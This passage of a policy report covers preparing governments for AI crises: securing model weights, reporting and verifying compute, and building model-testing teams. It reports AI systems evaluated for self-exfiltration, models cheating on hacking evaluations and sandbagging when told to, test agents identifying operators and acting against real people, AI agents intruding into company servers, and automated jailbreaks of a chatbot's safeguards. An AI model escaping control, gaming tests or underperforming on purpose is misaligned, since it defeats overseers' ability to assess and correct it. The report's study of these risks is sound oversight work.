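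The most important question Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge leaving open is probably whether companies can vet their own staff well enough. A private employer can use only the sources the law allows, which may not be enough to catch a recruit working for a capable foreign intelligence service. The draft suggests classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers. If companies turn out to need new powers, the timeline will depend on how quickly legislators act, even if the builders finish sooner.

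The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the strongest states, and whether suitable chips will be available in time. It is also unclear how much assurance a building provides if the company's own security chief certifies it. This avoids waiting for a government inspector, but the person making the decision works for a company that wants to open the building.

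### Whether companies would use it

Developers might not adopt SL5 even if it is workable. Nevo explains that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft, and may fall behind rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 could take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said this was not a careful estimate. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI showed interest by contributing to the draft standard, but according to the draft, their contributions do not necessarily mean they endorse all of it.

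Nevo argues that creating the option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is true of tools that go unused until activation, but special buildings and chips take money and engineers' time long before then. After activation, research would almost certainly slow down. Thiergart accepts that dividing up information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. The draft tries to limit this loss by letting people and AI systems experiment in confined spaces on the outer network, without waiting for a full human review of each program. A research team would need to try this for some months before anyone knows how well it works, which is a good reason to build a prototype soon.

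Another reason to doubt the value of securing weights is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If the only worry is criminals misusing the model, tens of billions of dollars is a lot to spend to delay them by a few months.

But the gap may not stay small. When UK AISI measured the gap in hacking ability in July, it cautioned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5. A gap of a few months could also matter a great deal if the stolen model can speed up the thief's own AI research.

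Thiergart's main reply to the argument that China is catching up anyway is that SL5 also guards against sabotage. When two countries are level in AI, each has more reason to damage the other's models or data centres, and a setback of weeks might be decisive if AI is improving itself. This reply is sensible, but it changes the purpose of SL5 to keeping a national project running, which benefits the public only if the project is reasonably safe.

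A stronger reason for isolation may be that it also restrains the model. A bandwidth cap slows an AI system trying to copy itself out, just as it slows a human thief. The draft recognises this threat but does not yet include measures specific to it. Thiergart thinks no containment could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that containment could give people time to find a better solution.

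### Where developers stand

AI companies do not publish their security levels. In February 2024, Ladish made an informed guess that most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. If both estimates were right, the typical company had advanced little in 15 months.

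Companies' published commitments were also modest. In 2025, Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic went further that May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection for its weights, including early limits on outgoing bandwidth, but it did not claim it could stop a state that specifically targeted it.

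Much of what developers have disclosed in 2026 concerns misuse. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in one set of tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement makes it harder to misuse the model through OpenAI's service, but someone who stole the weights could try to train the refusals away.

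This year's incidents, including the Discord group's access, provide some indirect evidence about security. Anthropic accidentally revealed that Mythos existed by leaving details in a publicly accessible database. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on 41 of its production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets.

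None of these reports describes stolen weights, and companies may guard their weights much better than they guard a test environment or a supplier's account. But SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and it requires suppliers to be as secure as the company. The Mythos episode suggests that Anthropic had not fully achieved this.

### Cheaper attacks

While developers work towards SL3, AI is greatly reducing the human effort that attacks require. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than an earlier network that Mythos beat in April and, unlike that network, had no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in without human help on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

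GPT-6.2 Astra completed the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. UK AISI said the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

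UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An AI company's defenders would presumably be watching for intruders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes separate tests on real software and hardware, in which the model completed 39 percent of the hard challenges but none in the top category, "Elite".

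Even with these limits, the result undermines any security plan based on what attackers could do in 2024. RAND sorted attackers by their people, money and skills at that time, and warned that some attacks could become much easier. If a few hundred dollars of computing can replace weeks of expert work, a criminal gang may be able to attempt attacks that once required a state. A company with unchanged defences could then drop from SL3 to SL2.

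Isolated networks should resist AI hackers better than most defences, since a hacker on the internet has no direct connection to them. That makes the slow, physical parts of SL5 more valuable, although the attacker can still try to recruit an employee or tamper with a delivery. For now, criminals who want Astra's full abilities have to get around OpenAI's safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards and use the model to try to steal its successor's weights.

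## Knowing where the computing power is and what it is used for

Anyone who steals a model still needs chips to run it on. If officials know where AI chips are and who uses them, they have some chance of finding a stolen model, or one that has copied itself out of its developer's control. The rules that would give them this knowledge are called compute reporting. The term covers at least four things: notice of large training runs, a register of data centres, records of who owns or rents chips, and technical proof of what the chips are doing. A government could demand notice of training runs within days, but technical proof of chip use may take years to develop.

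### What officials could do on the first day

If developers must report large training runs, a government that has just heard about a dangerous model can see which companies have models of that class and whom to phone. This may be enough in a simple crisis, because a developer can usually say within minutes where its own service runs a model.

Officials need to know where large data centres are in case a developer loses track of its model. In one scenario from Wasil and colleagues, safety staff fear that an AI system will soon hack its way out of the company's research space and copy itself to a remote data centre. If officials had a register of each large data centre's location, operator and capacity, they could contact every site able to run the copy. Otherwise, they would first have to ask chip makers and cloud companies for their customer lists.

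Records of who owns or rents chips would narrow the search. Many AI companies rent their computing power, so the operator of a data center may know little about what its customers do there. With these records, officials could look for a new customer who had rented a thousand chips since the escape, or for chips that a company had bought and quietly resold.

None of these records shows what a chip is computing. If an operator says it has shut the model down, officials need technical proof from the chips or from devices attached to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier has to check both that operators declare their uses of chips honestly and that those uses are permitted, and also that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. Excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if someone can hide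 another one, because a cheat will look for the weakest check.

### Measuring a training run

Most rules about training runs apply above a certain number of arithmetic operations. The usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the active parameters.

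Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but well short of the 10²⁶ used in American rules. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of that size.

Officials can check such a figure against the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 16,000 H100s would need about 69 days for the Llama run. If a company had 16,000 chips for a year and declared only this one run, an inspector could ask how the company used them for the other ten months.

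*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use training compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities and risks. A company can estimate this compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

### What the thresholds miss

Companies also use a great deal of compute to run finished models. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so Llama 3.1 would have to process about 47 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that running models takes about four times as much compute overall as training them, and expects that share to grow. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes any duty for running a model.

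This gap matters in a crisis because a thief who has the weights doesn't need to train anything. Compute used to run a model can also make it more capable, by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* therefore suggests a measure that combines training compute and running compute, though it describes the formula as imperfect.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. In this stage of training, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour what worked. California's law counts the compute this uses, but an outsider who applies the formula to the size of the original training data will leave it out, and developers seldom publish the amount. Reinforcement learning also requires chips to exchange less data, which makes it easier to spread across several sites.

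*Beyond Training* reports four ways to build a frontier model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing one, or use an unusually large amount of compute to run the finished model. A rule that counts all the compute that went into a model would catch some of the first three, if the developer kept honest records of where each part came from.

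### The reporting rules so far

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require reports to the Commerce Department. Developers had to disclose training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Few if any clusters were that large at the time.

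In September 2024, the department's export control agency proposed a detailed rule that would have required companies to report every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months. An earlier proposal would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model. The department had not finished either rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

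The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or learning that they will. A separate EU rule requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but not which AI chips they contain or who rents them.

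California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure. Both deal mainly with safety plans and incidents, and neither creates a register of data centres or chips.

The US executive order of June 2026 dropped compute as a criterion for which AI models it covers. Officials decide this with a classified test of hacking ability, and the order does not publicly define the covered models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

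Export controls have become the main American source of information about chips. Since January 2026, officials have considered some chip sales to China case by case if the seller checks its customers and guards against remote misuse, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give the government lists of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

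Until November, however, a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a third country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one.

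"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore covers far smaller users than Biden's order did, but only foreign ones.

### What governments can see today

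The European Commission should hear about the largest models that developers offer in Europe, but may never hear about a model that an American company uses only internally. The US government receives licence applications, some reports about exports and whatever information developers volunteer. The new rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but most of those records presumably stay with the companies unless officials ask for them. A company that trains a model in Virginia on its own chips has no general federal duty to report it.

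Intelligence agencies probably know a good deal more, and analysts can find many large data centres in satellite images. But there is no public evidence that any government has a complete list of AI chips or can check what they are used for. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with the dangers they happen to learn about and companies avoid regulation of the ones they hide. They expect Congress will eventually have to set reporting rules.

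### How long each part takes

The government can establish legal authority very quickly. The November rule took effect the day it was published, and the government is collecting comments afterwards. Biden's order required the first reports within 90 days, although almost 15 months were not enough to turn it into a finished regulation. A power that rests on one president's order can end as quickly as it began, so a lasting one probably needs a statute.

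Definitions take longer to settle. Under the November rule, two data centres count as one if they share work and data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether theirs do. The law firm expects the threshold and the method for adding sites together to be key issues in the comments. If companies answer these questions differently, officials will receive totals they cannot compare. The need for a common format also helped delay derivatives reporting after the 2008 crisis.

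Officials next need a baseline they can trust, and there are published estimates for this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement.

| Measure | Estimated lead time | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared data centres | Could start at once | Owners and governments admit inspectors |
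| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Operators report their chips and update the register after sales |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Engineers design, test and make them, then get access to the chips |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years | Manufacturers build them and they replace most older chips |

These rough figures assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the 11 September attacks, so they are close to minimum lead times. They also assume an adversary with the skills and budget of a leading state, which lengthens the estimates. A government that only wanted to check companies within its own borders could accept weaker devices and might finish sooner.

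The register may be harder to build than "under 1 year" suggests. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to track because they come from fewer than 20 factories. For existing chips, officials would have to combine companies' own reports with inspections of random samples, and perhaps install cameras to check that nobody moved chips between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes inspections as feasible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

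Technical proof depends on hardware that mostly does not exist yet. One design puts a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Features built into the chip itself would allow closer checks, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current security features could withstand a determined state. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and manufacturers have made many more chips since. External sensors are cheaper, but precise monitoring might require one for every chip, or millions in total.

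Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify compliance: features inside chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and spying. The last three need relatively little preparation. Cheats could probably get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. Hardly anyone was working on the specific engineering problems in early 2025, and one of the few grant programmes had awarded $4.1 million.

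Newer research may reduce the number of monitoring devices needed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, instead of fitting a monitor to each chip. The method gives raw evidence of what a known cluster did, but it cannot find undeclared clusters.

### Applying the lead-time test

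Officials with the legal power to demand current data can do so within a day, so they can wait until a crisis to write the demand. A large cloud company could probably answer quickly from its billing system. Officials can also get some past data this way, because chip makers keep sales records and cloud companies keep invoices. But sales records only show who first bought a chip, which may not reveal where it is now. Invoices show how many hours a customer paid for but not what the customer ran, and no later order can recover that information if nobody logged it.

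The case of the register is less clear-cut. Building it in just under a year would be too slow for the five to nine months' notice estimated earlier for hacking abilities that spread through open-weight models. The technical devices would arrive even later, and they could not reconstruct what a chip did before engineers installed them.

Today's unmarked chips will make up a shrinking share of total computing capacity as chip production grows. If total capacity grows 2.5 times a year, as the quarterly additions have, these chips will make up 40 percent of it in one year, 16 percent in two and 6 percent in three. But they would remain usable, and a small share of a very large total may be enough for one dangerous project. Each year of delay in marking new chips would also leave 2.5 times as much unmarked capacity.

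### Secrecy, evasion and cheaper training

A list of everyone who rents AI chips would include hospitals, newspapers and companies with unannounced products. Baker and colleagues would limit oversight to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, which excludes nearly all users. That is a convincing answer to concerns about confidentiality for now, but it may not last. Scher and Thiergart think that a cheating state might split one training run among many sites with about 5,000 chips each, and that governments may then need to watch fairly small data centres. Expanding oversight to prevent such evasion would bring in more ordinary users.

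Governments could reduce the intrusion by leaving detailed records with the companies. A law could require operators to keep these records in a common format for two years and to practise handing them over within a day. Officials would hold only the basic register, and the detailed records would be a reserve capacity they could activate quickly. However, a company under suspicion could alter its records, so somebody would have to audit them occasionally.

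Trade secrets are a more serious problem for technical proof than for a register. A company's weights and training methods are worth far more to a rival than the address of its data centre, though a register would still interest thieves and saboteurs. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks inside sealed hardware that releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail". UK AISI has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But the sealing technology is imperfect. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's products of this type.

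Verification could also give whoever runs it too much power, especially if the same equipment can switch chips off. Baker and colleagues accept this and propose requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This safeguard would slow the response to an emergency unless the parties had practised agreeing quickly.

Someone trying to evade a register could build a data centre underground or underwater, or disguise it as something else. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret buildings. Baker and colleagues add that large projects are hard to keep secret because any of the many people involved might talk. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Leaks are becoming a weaker safeguard, though, because AI now does much of the work that those people did.

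The hardest objection to answer may be that compute needs are falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. At that pace, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below even the EU's threshold.

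Regulators can change compute thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update its threshold without full parliamentary approval, and recommends regular reviews by experts. But it is not obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. It has to rise over time to keep covering only the few most advanced models, but covering every model that could help someone build a weapon means lowering it until it reaches small companies and universities.

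Baker and colleagues choose the first option. They do not think anyone can hold back a given ability indefinitely by controlling compute, and they want oversight to reveal the newest abilities early enough for others to prepare defences. Testing models directly, as the June 2026 order does, avoids having to choose a number. But testing can't begin until a model exists, whereas notice of a training run can reach testers months earlier.

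## Teams that can test advanced models

Advance notice of a training run helps only if a team is ready to test the model when it arrives. An experienced team can produce useful results in about a week. Britain had no such team in April 2023, and even with £100 million and the prime minister's support, it took most of a year to start testing models before their release.

### From receiving a model to advising a minister

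Suppose a developer hands over a new model three weeks before release, and a minister wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers start by choosing or building tests. The simplest tests UK AISI uses are sets of questions, with more than 280 each for chemistry and biology. Experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 48 percent on the chemistry set and 38 percent on the biology set, which gives the testers a baseline. In other tests, the model writes a laboratory procedure or breaks into a simulated network. The most realistic tests measure how much the model helps people with a task.

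The testers then try to bring out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. They give it tools, plenty of computing power and a scaffold, which is software that helps it plan and carry out a long task. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised success rates on one set of programming tasks by almost 40 percent. Testers who skip this step might wrongly report that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

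Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do, so someone has to read the transcripts, which record what the model did. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages to see whether a model found its answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model might also do badly on purpose. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen models do this when told to, but had no evidence of any doing it spontaneously.

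Testers also attack the model's safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so the more useful measurement is how much work that takes. The expert effort differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

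Finally, the team has to judge what the results mean. A model can beat biologists on written questions and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. The minister needs a conclusion that accounts for this and states how sure the testers are. UK AISI gave this sort of advice on 29 November 2026 in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

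### Running a test and creating a valid one

UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it may have had access earlier. Its red team, which simulates attacks, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT. These times measure how quickly an existing team can act, since the tests, the software and people who knew how to use them were already in place.

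Creating a new test takes much longer. Someone has to decide which real danger it should represent, find experts to write the tasks, measure how well humans do, and check that a high score indicates the danger and not some easier skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute stopped relying on public hacking puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. UK AISI designed its own networks instead, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

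There is no public estimate of how long it takes to build such a test from scratch, but IFP expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into building tests. It also assumes that finished tests can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic, at least for hacking, given how quickly Mythos and the Astra models outgrew UK AISI's tests.

Researchers do not yet know how to test well for some dangers. IFP lists detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, as an open research problem. Open-weight models are also hard to test, because anyone can retrain them, connect them to new tools or remove their refusals. Testers can attack a closed model's safeguards in the same service that people will use, but for an open-weight model they have to predict the most dangerous version that anyone will make.

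The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists retraining, new tools and outside research advances as reasons to test a model again. But an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn after release if a second test shows that it is dangerous. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that later retraining might undo it. A team's correct assessment of such a model at release could therefore be out of date a month later.

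### What an informative test costs

Testers normally limit how much computing power a model can use on each task, measured in tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, shows that a low limit can badly understate what a model can do. Models solved about 8 percent of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed 50 million. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of hacking tasks that the leading models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14. But more computing power did not help on a set of health questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

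The limit also affects estimates of warning time. UK AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking ability came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month figure, task length would double about every three months, and three doublings would take nine months, not the 14 calculated earlier.

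At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, running 78 hacking tasks ten times each would cost at most about $10,000 with the low limit and $195,000 with the high one. A government can easily afford either. But UK AISI estimates that work that takes a person a week requires billions of tokens. Running a hundred such tasks ten times each, at two billion tokens per attempt, would cost $10 million for a single model.

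Falling prices would reduce that bill. UK AISI is also trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, and it has released software that stops repeating a task once the result is precise enough. For now, staff probably cost a testing team far more than computing does, but that could change as models take on longer tasks.

### How Britain built its institute

The British government modelled its AI Foundation Model Taskforce on the taskforce that bought its COVID-19 vaccines. It provided an initial £100 million and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, who would report directly to the prime minister and technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. At a summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, now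 called the AI Security Institute.

| Date | Months since the announcement | What Britain had |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0 | A newly announced taskforce |
| September 2023 | 5 | Researchers with over 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI |
| October 2023 | 6 | A research team three times as large, and 11 partner organisations |
| February 2024 | 10 | 23 technical researchers, and tests of unreleased models under way |
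| May 2024 | 13 | More than 30 researchers, and the first published test results |
| December 2025 | 32 | More than 30 advanced models tested |
| May 2026 | 37 | About 100 employees and £360 million of government backing |

The early figures come from the taskforce's own progress reports, including Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, and years of experience are an odd way to measure a team. The later milestones are easier to interpret. AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced results from tests the institute ran in April 2024 on models already available to the public. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the institute was also running exercises to help government departments coordinate faster in a crisis.

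Ten months is probably fairly close to the minimum lead time for a government starting from nothing in 2023, because the taskforce had so much money and political support. Outsiders also helped a good deal. According to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, AI companies promised the taskforce deep access to their models, and its partners included the research groups ARC Evals and RAND and the security firm Trail of Bits. Even so, ten months is longer than the five to nine months' notice estimated earlier for hacking abilities that spread through open-weight models.

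A government starting today could copy some of this work. On its first anniversary, the AI Security Institute recalled that it had begun with "no playbook". It has since published much of its software, including Inspect, a testing framework that several other national institutes use. But the models are harder to test than in 2023, and AI companies pay more for the people who can do it, so a newcomer might not finish any sooner.

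In October 2026, the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million and put £100 million towards a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### What CAISI has and what it needs

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget, apparently because it leaves out the loan. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year on UK AISI.

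To estimate what CAISI would need, IFP listed the jobs that the White House's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had assigned it, then worked out the staff, computing and other costs. IFP also interviewed people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for technical staff, or about $350,000 a year including other employment costs.

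A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests for the gravest risks and write baseline standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry and foreign partners. The full version would cost up to $84 million:

- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run tests and monitor AI progress
- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries
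- $3.5 million to bring AI expertise into government
- about $32 million for support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing

If the first item is spent almost entirely on staff, it would pay for about 70 people, which is plausible compared with UK AISI's workforce. The computing allowance looks less plausible. IFP sets it at 8 percent of spending on staff and overheads, or less than $6 million a year. That would cover many rounds of today's hacking tests, but not one round of the week-long tasks in the example above.

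The president requested $27 million for 2027, close to the cost of IFP's limited version, but officials prepared the request before Mythos appeared. IFP wants Congress to provide more and also suggests moving money from other parts of the Commerce Department. Neither source of money would produce a trained team immediately, and IFP's cost estimates don't cover how long it would take to build one.

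### How quickly a team can be lost

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, although UK AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

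In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science and cyber advisers, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

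A direct route to the White House could be useful to CAISI in a crisis, since it had little influence on the government's decisions about Anthropic's models in June 2026, even though it seems to have tested at least one of them. UK AISI also has a direct route to the top of its government, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister in 2026. But UK AISI still publishes many of its findings, which lets outsiders compare them with what ministers say. Unless CAISI publishes its findings, it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether its advice has changed on its way to the president.

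The White House took four days to remove a director, and one order can end publication. CAISI's technical skill seems to have lasted longer. Transformer's sources said it was still testing frontier models, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher, was still its head of AI safety. The Associated Press has since reported departures, but not how many. A later administration could lift the publishing ban in an afternoon, but it might need years to replace the people who had left and convince readers that the reports were complete. Political change does not have to do this much damage, since UK AISI has continued under three prime ministers.

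UK AISI had a different problem. It kept its staff and budget but lost access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until the US government had tested them, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK* (2026). Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model.

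*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration reversed the request in October. The reversal came 17 days after the request was first reported, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). That is a short time for a routine evaluation programme, but in a crisis it could be longer than the entire period in which testing would be useful. UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Parliament could grant it that power, but an American company might still refuse if its own government told it to.

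### The slow parts

Recruitment is slow partly because of pay. Outside its senior leadership, UK AISI can offer up to £145,000 a year, while some of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. An emergency budget could narrow that gap quickly, but it would do less to speed up security clearances, which investigators have to complete one person at a time. Some UK AISI staff came from British intelligence agencies and presumably already had clearances, but few people have both that background and the technical skill.

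Testers also need classified knowledge, because they cannot judge whether a model reveals an important step in making a weapon without knowing which steps matter. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which have the experts. Those departments would have to agree on who may see the questions, the answers and the model before anyone could run a test.

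Secure test environments are hard to build. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent confined to one of its test environments had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator. The institute changed its security arrangements after agents in a later test acted against real people and organisations. In October, when it had been testing models for almost three years, it said some of that security work remained.

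Access agreements depend on developers finding the testing useful, as well as on a record of keeping secrets. Beaumont, then UK AISI's director, said companies keep cooperating because its tests are rigorous and reproducible. He had an interest in saying so, but the companies' documents support him. Transformer found that the reports published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Anthropic's Fable model listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The New York Times reports that UK AISI still does not learn how developers train their leading models.

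That record probably takes the longest to build. Security experts widely cited UK AISI's findings on Mythos within days, having had more than two years to examine the institute's earlier work. A new team could run the same tests and get the same scores, but a minister deciding whether to shut down a profitable service would have less reason to rely on them.

### Borrowed, private, allied and automated testers

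Borrowing staff from the developer would be one of the fastest ways to enlarge a team, and they already know how to get the most out of the model. But they may have a conflict of interest, because they may own shares in the company and expect to return there. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined the taskforce, but the stake's value has since risen so much that few people on a three-month loan would do the same. A government could limit the conflict by having company staff help draw out the model's capabilities while its own staff interpret the results, though it would still need enough staff of its own to do that. IFP considers even staff loans from other US agencies too piecemeal to support a limited CAISI.

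Private evaluators can shorten the lead time more safely if the government chooses and pays them. Britain's taskforce used outside groups from the start, and UK AISI still works with the security firm Irregular. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help set requirements for private testing firms, and Britain's accreditation service could certify those firms. A draft US bill would require leading developers to hire a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Private firms also need clearances to use classified information, so a government would have to arrange these before a crisis.

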